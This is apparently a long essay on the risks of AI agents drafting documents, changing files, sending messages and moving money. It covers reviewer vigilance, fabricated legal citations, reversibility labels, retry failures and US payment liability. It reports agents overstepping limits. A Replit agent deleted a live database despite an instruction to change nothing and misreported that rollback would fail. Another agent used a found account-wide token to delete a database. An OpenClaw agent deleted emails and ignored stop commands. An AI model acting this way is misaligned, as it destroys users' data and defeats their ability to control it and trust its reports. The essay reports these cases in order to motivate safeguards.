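A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but its user has less reason to look for them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how far these effects cancel for a perfectly rational reviewer. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and κ the average time it takes to find the error if there is one. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the reviewer has found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error takes up R minutes if the reviewer finds and repairs it, and c minutes if it gets through.

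The chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is q·e^(−V/κ), which falls as the reviewer reads. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while this chance is above

q† = κ/(c − R).

The reviewer therefore stops at q†, whatever q was at the start. The results below use κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which give a q† of about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error (q) | Minutes of checking | Chance of catching it (d) | Errors sent per 1,000 drafts |
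|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

Improving the agent from a 10% error rate to a 1% error rate saves the user more than 11 minutes a draft but doesn't reduce the number of errors sent. The user has chosen to take the improvement as saved time, which isn't irrational. But an estimate that combines the new agent's error rate with the old agent's d will be far too optimistic. At a 1% error rate, the old d of 92% would imply 0.85 errors sent per 1,000 drafts, a tenth of the true number.

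Users do worse when they overestimate the agent. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking drafts that each contained nine figures. When the reviewer's estimate of the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures than when the estimate was correct, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

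Experiments on people suggest the same thing, though none tests exactly this. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looking for target items missed a larger share of them when the targets were rarer. In one experiment, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding more people's judgments didn't lower the miss rate.

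*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. No group saw errors from the start, so the study can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the early run of correct suggestions.

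Editors noticed the missing baking powder more often in the better draft, which is weak evidence in the other direction. With 14 editors in total, the difference could easily be chance, but it is plausible that editors of the weaker draft missed the omission because other repairs took up their attention.

### An invented case in an Illinois court

Court filings offer useful examples of this kind of review failing, because a judge often establishes afterwards who checked what. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a post-trial brief that a law firm of about 440 lawyers filed in Illinois. A partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of the brief, and one of the key cases it cited did not exist.

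The firm had several chances to catch the errors. Its policy required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and other partners, including the lead lawyer, reviewed the brief before filing. But the partner who wrote the passage knew that colleagues would review it, and the lead lawyer didn't consider checking cases part of a final review. Two reviewers who check the citations independently and each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% of them, but they will catch none if each leaves the citations to the other.

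The opposing lawyers noticed while preparing their response and told the court that the case appeared to be invented. The lead lawyer argued that it was only one citation out of 58, so the opposing lawyers looked further and found 14 instances where the cited cases did not support the brief. They also found AI hallucinations in two of the firm's earlier filings in the same case. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

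Someone did catch the error, but only after the detection window had closed. A shopper who finds the wrong shoes in the box can still return them, but by the time an opponent finds a fake case, the lawyer has already filed it, and the discovery triggers the penalty.

The loss can also exceed the fine. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations personally. After two more filings with false citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the client lost the case. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

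These errors are among the easiest to catch for anyone who looks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reports another New York case, in which the judge wrote that a manual check would have exposed each fabricated citation instantly. The check also has to cover the final version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotes and fined the lawyer $1,000.

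The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such cases. It listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases* (2025). The total was 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. The database grew by nearly three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since, with no further acceleration between May and October.

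The database can't be used to estimate d because it leaves out fabrications that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged.

### Four drafts that the user only skims

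Most drafts have no opposing lawyer to check them. The table compares four drafts, assuming the user reads each one quickly and looks nothing up.

| Draft | A mistake that matters | Would a skim catch it? | Does it still meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday note | Wrong name | Usually | Yes |
| Job application | Invented qualification | Sometimes | Only if losing that job is tolerable |
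| Contract clause | Missing limit on liability | Rarely | No |
| Tax letter | Wrong figure | Rarely | Only if little tax is at stake |

The worst likely error in the birthday note is embarrassing, and an apology repairs most of the harm. A larger risk may be that the recipient finds out an AI wrote it. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes a study of more than 1,300 people that found a "disclosure penalty" when participants knew a message was AI-generated. Reviewing the text can't remove that risk, but the harm is still small.

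A job application drafted by an agent is fairly easy to check because applicants know their own history. Anyone who reads the draft slowly will notice a certificate they never earned. Someone who skims might miss it and lose an offer when the employer asks to see the certificate. One lost application may be tolerable, but if the agent reuses the same paragraph in 40 applications, the error appears in all of them.

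The contract clause fails the bounded-harm condition even though its expected loss can be small. Suppose an agent drafts contracts for a freelance designer, and each should limit the designer's liability to the fee. If the agent omits the limit in one contract in 1,000, and one in ten of those omissions leads to a $200,000 claim, the average cost is $20 a contract. The designer might be willing to pay $20 for the convenience but could not pay $200,000. The omission may also go unnoticed for years, until the other side has a reason to point it out.

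The harm from an error in the tax letter depends on the sum involved. If the agent turns $6,300 of deductible expenses into $3,600, a user who pays tax at 25% loses $675, and the tax office may have no reason to query a claim that is too low. An error in the user's favour is more likely to attract attention, and possibly a penalty. Unlike the missing clause, a wrong figure is easy to find with the receipts at hand, so a user who spends five minutes comparing the numbers can meet the conditions even when more tax is at stake.

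### Human drafts contain errors too

A defender of drafting agents can fairly object that people also make mistakes, so an agent's letter should be compared with one a person would write, not with a perfect one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 published AI papers, more than four per paper. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones.

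Whether to use the agent therefore depends on how many extra errors the user sends by using it, and whether the time saved is worth them. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to get the break-even time for fixing an error. If an agent saves 18 minutes a draft and the user sends three more errors per 100 drafts, the agent is worth using as long as an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. A wrong name in a birthday note takes far less than ten hours to fix, but a missing liability limit could take far longer. An agent that saves time and adds no errors is worth using for both.

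The objection is weaker for omissions and invented sources. When Do and colleagues had people write the cooking description from scratch, 14 of 16 included the baking powder, compared with 6 of the 14 who edited a draft. A lawyer who finds and reads a case may misunderstand it, but is unlikely to cite one that doesn't exist.

Careful review can also use up the time the agent saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would have spent writing their own. Do and colleagues suggest that software could hold back the draft until the user has looked at the material. Similarly, the designer could list the contract's required terms before opening the agent's version, which would make a missing limit on liability much easier to notice.

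## Changing files, mailboxes and accounts: what can be undone

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the current term and a year of constitutional law notes. Claude also asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered all of them from Dropbox's version history.

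These deletions had already happened when Baude heard of them, whereas a drafted letter does nothing until the user sends it. The gross loss could have been months of work. Claude reported the mistake, so d was effectively 1, and Dropbox had kept old versions, so r was close to 1. The net loss was the time it took to restore the files.

An agent's account of the damage can also be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it, despite an instruction to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that Replit's rollback function would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. A user who believed the agent would not have tried to recover the data, so r would have been zero even though recovery was possible.

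### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

1. Something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The user can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Baude's files met all three. Other recent deletions did not.

In October an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish season of *The Challenge*, a television competition. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from the raw footage, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). TV4, which commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

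A backup also does little good if the agent can delete it along with the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose agent was clearing out a test folder in September. The agent followed 614 links in the folder to live files and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the file contents that the version-control program Git had stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents.

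PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, did not meet the second requirement. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database with a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). PocketOS therefore lost little data, but it had no way to restore the database without Railway. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that the same kind of deletion was permanent.

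The second requirement matters for accounts too. If an agent changes the password and recovery address on an email account without recording the new ones, the user can easily say what the old settings were but can't sign in to restore them.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

A backup can restore a computer's data, but it can't undo a disclosure, because whoever saw the information still knows it. Suppose an agent shares a folder of tax returns through a public link, and the user notices an hour later and turns the link off. Every file and setting is back as it was, but anyone who opened the link may have kept a copy, and the user may never find out whether anyone did.

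Waghmare and Sufi put any intentional delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can later delete the message. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Each view fits some emails. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical report sent to the wrong client. An agent's permission to send email should therefore depend on what the email contains.

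Some disclosures are side effects of other changes. When an agent moves a calendar event, the guests may receive a notice. The user can move the event back, but the guests have still seen the change. Reading a web page can also disclose private data if the address that the agent requests contains it, and attackers can exploit this.

### Labels for how reversible an action is

In their scheme, Reversibility Classes, Waghmare and Sufi give each tool one of five labels so that software can decide when an agent must ask its user. They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

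| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act without asking | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The user writes back a saved state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
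| R4, irreversible | No known remedy | Never act alone | 115 |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 57% are in R4. The share of an agent's changes that are irreversible could differ from 57%, because an agent may use some tools constantly and others never, and because the scheme labels a tool by its broadest effect unless a rule covers a narrower use.

The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. These ratings matched the labels for 75 tools (51%), were more cautious for 67 and less cautious for six. The match rate is a poor estimate of the labels' accuracy because the review was not independent. Sufi is one of the scheme's authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

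The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable, but the review put only two tools from the whole sample in that class. The labels would let an agent use 65 of the sampled tools without asking, but the review put at least 32 of those in classes where the agent should ask. This share would probably be lower across all 536 tools, because the sample included every tool labelled restorable but only a tenth of those labelled as having no effect.

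Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to count possible failures. A label can't settle these points in advance because they depend on the user's set-up. Anyone who relies on an R1 label should read it as a claim about a particular set-up, and test the undo on an unimportant file before relying on it.

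When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text, whether the text came back depended on the browser and on how the page handled it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, came back in none of the three, while text that the page had saved after every keystroke came back in all of them. The researchers also found an exception to one of their R1 labels. The documented way to undo a saved version in Git restored the files but lost the record of a merge in progress.

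Toolmakers can attach their own hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are no substitute for separate labels. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes, the classes differed from their own labels for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without the approval that the labels required.

The labels also don't reduce interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi applied their system to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Users who face that many requests may start approving them without looking, which would lower d.

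### Lost confirmations and duplicate actions

An agent that chooses the right action can still cause harm if it gets no confirmation that the action worked. Suppose an agent sends a message through a server. The server delivers the message, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent receives an error and tries again, so the recipient gets two messages.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from a lost confirmation, meaning that they finish the task without omitting or repeating anything. It ran each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The main study covered 2,880 pairs of runs across 12 workflows, including messaging, file storage and customer records. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from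 the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time.

The main study used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, so Sah and colleagues later ran the same tasks with two newer ones. The table shows the results when the agent's software simply retried after an error, up to three times.

| Models | Success in normal runs, all methods | Recovery with simple retries | Runs with duplicate actions |
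|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

The newer models did no better, but 12 workflows are too few to rank models. Gemini's true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 44%. Neither newer model is among the strongest available, and a stronger model might check before retrying if its software allowed it.

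With simple retries, the newer models recovered 78.4% of the time when the connection failed before the server had changed anything, but 21.5% when it failed afterwards. Both faults can look the same to the agent, which sends a request and gets no answer. Simple retries never worked when a fault struck halfway through a change on the four workflows that Sah and colleagues tested.

On those four workflows, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 43.1% to 75.0% when the agent's software checked for the result before trying again. When a change was left half done, checking first worked on only one of the four, because the agent could not always see the partial result or repair it.

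The best remedy was to have the server ignore any request that repeated an earlier request's idempotency key, an identifier the program attaches to each request. In the original set-up, servers did this in only three of the 12 workflows, and the newer models recovered 33.2% of the time with keys attached. When Sah and colleagues added the feature to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates.

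A realistic-usage test can miss this problem if its simulated servers always reply. Suppose confirmations go missing on 1% of real tasks and the agent recovers from 46.7% of these faults. It would fail on about 0.5% of the tasks that a test without faults counts as successes, which is five times the 0.1% bound calculated from the hypothetical grocery agent's 3,000 error-free orders. The harm depends on the task, since a user can delete a duplicate file in seconds but can't take back a duplicate message.

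### Snapshots and delayed deletion

A user or provider can often make an irreversible action reversible by changing the system around the agent. A snapshot saves the state before a change. Delayed deletion hides a file or database immediately but erases it only after a waiting period.

PocketOS lost its database because Railway delayed only some deletions. Customers who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that requests through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately. The agent had found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and used it to send such a request. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now covers such requests too.

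Home computers have a similar gap. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos. Futurism reports that Claude used the command "rm -rf", which erases files without moving them to the trash. Apple support later helped Davidov recover the photos through iCloud, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says that users can recover deleted files for 30 days, but not files they have permanently removed. An agent with permission to empty the trash can therefore leave its user unable to recover deleted files.

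The length of the delay largely determines d. Suppose a user takes ten days on average to notice an unwanted change and is equally likely to notice on any day. If the window lasts W days, the chance of noticing in time is

d = 1 − e^(−W/10).

The table applies this formula to several real windows. Railway's *Backups* gives the snapshot schedules, and Replit's *Data recovery* lists the seven-day history for live databases on its Core plan.

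| Protection | Longest window | Chance of noticing in time | Work lost on restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, delayed deletion | 2 days | 18% | None |
| Railway, daily snapshots | 6 days | 45% | Up to 1 day |
| Replit, restore to a chosen time | 7 days | 50% | Little or none |
| Railway, weekly snapshots | 27 days | 93% | Up to 7 days |
| iCloud, deleted files | 30 days | 95% | None |
| Railway, monthly snapshots | 89 days | Over 99% | Up to 30 days |

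These percentages slightly overstate how well the snapshots work, because the last good one may already be a day, a week or a month old when the damage happens. They also apply only to damage inside a database. Deleting the whole database can delete its snapshots as well, as PocketOS found, though Railway now delays that deletion too.

A 48-hour window for undoing changes is long enough for a company whose website has stopped working, but not for someone whose agent has deleted a folder they open twice a year. A longer window requires more storage, which is usually cheap. Privacy can matter more, because a user who deletes an embarrassing letter may not want a copy to survive for three months.

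A snapshot must be saved before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, the system did not apply an edit if it couldn't save a copy first. This is a good rule for personal agents, although a full disk would stop the agent from working.

### Delayed sending

The same idea partly works for messages. Mail programs with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds before sending it. An agent's outbox could hold messages for an hour, which would leave more time to cancel a mistaken email. Once the email is sent, whatever it disclosed can't be taken back.

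Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner can't reduce the harm from an irreversible step an agent has already taken. The remedy is to change the tools or delay the step. Holding every message would be irritating, because a reply about tonight's dinner is useless tomorrow. A reasonable compromise is to hold messages that have attachments or go to new recipients, and send the rest immediately.

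The hold helps only if the user checks the outbox. A wrong recipient is easy to spot there, but a wrong figure in an attachment is as hard to catch as in any other draft.

The mail service should enforce the hold, because an agent can lose its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox and told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that the inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction to ask. The agent also ignored repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to shut it down from the computer running it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

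### When somebody else has edited the file since

Restoring an old copy can destroy newer work. Suppose two teachers share a syllabus. On Monday an agent puts the wrong page numbers in it, on Tuesday one teacher adds a reading, and on Wednesday the other notices the mistake and restores the copy from before the agent's edit. This corrects the page numbers but deletes the new reading.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, using four versions of the file. The first always restored the saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

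| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

All four versions gave the same results. The tests used short text files and one later edit at a time, so they don't show how well merging works on a spreadsheet or a photo album.

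The same thing happened with databases. An agent created a table, somebody then added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check comparing the two states would have passed. In Git, a colleague saved a version after the agent did, so the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

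Longer windows make this problem worse. If the user takes ten days on average to notice a mistake, they have a 95% chance of noticing it within a 30-day window. But if a colleague also edits the file about once every ten days, the user notices before the colleague's next edit only about half the time. In the other half, someone has to merge the two versions or decide whose work to keep. When people share files, faster detection therefore raises r as well as d.

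An agent may also keep an error in its memory after the user restores the file. If the agent noted the wrong page numbers for later use, it may put them back the next time it edits the syllabus. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it. It calls rollback "the rarest capability". Until rollback is more common, a user who restores a file should also check what the agent has remembered about it.

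## Moving money and investing it

A user can restore a deleted file from a saved copy, but can recover a mistaken payment only if somebody else gives up the money. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a roofer a $2,000 deposit, and the agent sends it to a stranger with a similar name. The roofer calls the next morning to ask where the deposit is, so d is close to 1. The share recovered, r, depends on how the agent paid.

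| How the agent paid | Main US rule | Time limit | Who probably bears the agent's mistake | Who bears a thief's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank transfer | Regulation E | 60 days from the statement to report an error | User | Bank, apart from the first $50 if the user reports promptly |
| Domestic wire | UCC Article 4A | Until the bank acts on the order; up to a year to contest an unauthorised one | User | Often the user, if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |
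| Cryptocurrency | No settled consumer rule | Minutes, until the network confirms | User | User |

The stranger has no right to keep the money and might return it if asked. Otherwise the user would have to sue, which could cost more than $2,000.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers debit cards, payment apps and most electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

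Consumers who meet that definition have strong protection. According to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, someone who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the theft owes at most $50. Reporting later can raise this to $500 if the thief makes further transfers in the meantime. If the consumer doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, their liability has no fixed cap for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

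The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login. If a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, the consumer is "fully liable", as with a credit card, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If the agent counts as such a person, the user is liable for the whole $2,000, even though they noticed within a day and got nothing for the money.

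Someone who deliberately gives an agent their login may have no limit on their liability, whereas a careless customer keeps the $50 limit. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, negligence, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, cannot increase a consumer's liability.

The exclusion doesn't apply if somebody obtained the login by fraud. The CFPB gives the example of a consumer who shares account details with a company. If a hacker steals the details from the company's computers and sends a payment, the consumer is protected. A user could therefore owe $50 if a thief stole the login from the agent's provider and took $2,000, but the full $2,000 if the agent lost the money by mistake.

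Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, which it treats separately from unauthorised ones. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer, warns banks that they might have to pay for agents' mistakes in either category. Lande imagines an agent that orders 260 chicken nuggets with its user's debit card, and notes that a customer who claims the purchase was unauthorised must show that they received no benefit. The roofer's customer could show this more easily than a customer who received the nuggets. But the transfer is hard to call incorrect, because the bank sent the $2,000 where the agent told it to.

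If the payment was a debit card purchase, the user may also be able to dispute it under the card network's own rules.

### Whether software counts as a "person"

The exclusion covers a "person" to whom the consumer gave access, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which an AI agent is not. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, treats it as an open question whether a consumer who gives an agent access to their account has "provided" an access device. It also leaves open what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or somebody compromises it.

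It might seem that the user wins if software is not a person, because the exclusion then can't apply. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires "a person other than the consumer" to have started it. There are at least three ways to read the roofer payment:

- **The agent is the person.** The user gave it access, so the exclusion applies and the user pays.
- **The agent's provider is the person.** A company is an organisation, so it fits the definition. If the user gave the company access, the exclusion applies again.
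- **The agent is a tool, like a web browser.** The user then started the transfer, so it was never unauthorised.

The user loses on all three. To win, the user would need a court to decide that the provider made the transfer but that the user had not given the provider access, perhaps because the agent runs on the user's own computer. Another possibility is that the provider obtained the login by fraud, by misleading the user about what the agent would do. Lande raises a version of this fraud argument, but it wouldn't cover an agent's mistake if the provider had described the agent fairly.

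The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised, which gives the user one procedural advantage. But if an agent made the transfer, a record that the user handed over the login may be enough proof.

On balance, the text of the regulation supports Goodwin's view that the user, not the bank, is responsible for what the agent does. But at a Senate hearing, Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata declined to say who should be responsible if a rogue agent moved a customer's money, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

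### What the banks changed in late 2026

Without waiting for a court, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October 2026 that outside agents may not act inside customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money.

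Wells Fargo still allows agents but puts the risk on the customer. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat an AI tool's requests as the customer's own, according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. Customers must also withdraw the agent's access when necessary, keep proof that they did and show it on request, as Realtid's *Bankerna* describes. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on. Under the terms, customers remain liable until they notify the bank, so it is safer to do that before telling the agent to stop.

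Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* has the most explicit terms. Under it, the bank treats an agent's instructions as authorised even if they conflict with the customer's prompts, and accepts no duty to investigate. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers who use the bank's own AI tools face no extra liability.

Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank may not use an agreement to impose more liability for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows. So if a court decided that the roofer payment was unauthorised, Citibank's clause would not protect the bank. If the payment was authorised, the bank hardly needs the clause. In practice, the new terms may matter most because customers who read them will assume they have no claim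 and never make one.

### Wires

Wire transfers follow different rules, mainly Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly the same form. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), Regulation E gives banks time to investigate and reverse payments, while Article 4A favours speed and finality. Article 4A's approach suits businesses that send each other large sums, because a company that receives $5 million for a building needs to know that the payment is final before it hands over the keys.

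Article 4A protects consumers less than Regulation E does. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order, even if they never authorised it. An agent with the user's login and access to their text messages would pass that check.

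The check also isn't designed to catch mistakes. Under Citibank's agreement, the security procedure verifies who sent the order, not whether its contents are right. A customer who supplies a wrong account number bears the loss. The roofer's name on the order may not help either, because Article 4A generally lets the receiving bank pay by account number without checking that the name matches.

A sender has the right to cancel a payment only if the notice reaches the bank in time for it to act before carrying out the order. For an online wire, that may be only minutes. After the recipient's bank has accepted the money, cancellation needs that bank's agreement, and the law allows it only in a few cases, such as a duplicate payment or a payment to someone who wasn't owed it. The roofer payment qualifies, but the recipient's bank can still refuse, and the stranger may have already withdrawn the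 money.

Federal law treats most wires that consumers send abroad as remittance transfers, which come with an extra right. The sender can usually cancel within 30 minutes of paying if the recipient hasn't already received the money.

A pending case could bring domestic wires partly under Regulation E. New York's attorney general sued Citibank over its treatment of fraud victims, and in January 2025 a federal judge let part of the claim proceed. The statute behind Regulation E exempts transfers that a bank makes through an interbank wire service. Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply To Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* explains that the judge divided a consumer wire into three parts and applied the exemption only to the part between the banks, so Regulation E would cover the debit from the customer's account. Citibank argues that a wire is a single transfer, and that Congress would not have needed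 to add protection for remittances in 2010 if the law already covered consumer wires. The appeal court heard the case in April 2026, and in May Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year.

A win for New York would help victims of fraud much more than users of agents. Orrick's *Managing Fraud Risk in Consumer Wires* (2025) notes that banks would have to investigate reports and generally credit the disputed sum within ten business days. But the same exclusion for people who share their logins would apply to the roofer's customer, who would probably still bear the $2,000 loss.

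### Cryptocurrency

Unlike a bank payment, a Bitcoin payment has no party with the power to reverse it. The sender's software signs a transaction and broadcasts it, and one of the computers that maintain the network adds it to a block. A new block is added about every ten minutes on average. Until the transaction is in a block, the sender can sometimes replace it by offering a higher fee. Each later block makes the transaction harder to reverse, and many recipients treat it as final after six. The user can recover the money only if whoever controls the receiving address sends it back, and the user may not know who that is.

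Wallet software rejects most Bitcoin addresses that contain a typing error, because each address includes a checksum, extra characters calculated from the rest. The software can't detect that an agent copied a valid address belonging to the wrong person.

Ten minutes is a very short detection window. If users take ten days on average to notice a problem, as in the earlier example of deleted files, the chance of noticing within ten minutes is

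d = 1 − e^(−10/14,400) ≈ 0.07%.

An instant alert that cuts the average to one hour raises this to 15%. The net loss on the $2,000 would then be at least $1,700, even if every cancellation attempt worked.

The Consumer Bankers Association says Regulation E's application to cryptocurrency is unclear. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed treating some digital-currency accounts as covered, but it withdrew the proposal that May. Stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, differ slightly from other cryptocurrencies because some issuers can freeze them at a given address. Issuers do this mainly for courts and the police. A user whose agent mistyped an instruction has no general right to request a freeze.

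The white paper also warns that agents looking for lower fees may route payments through these newer systems. An agent told to "pay as cheaply as possible" might save its user $3 in fees by giving up the right to a refund. The user, not the agent, should therefore choose the payment method.

### The British rules

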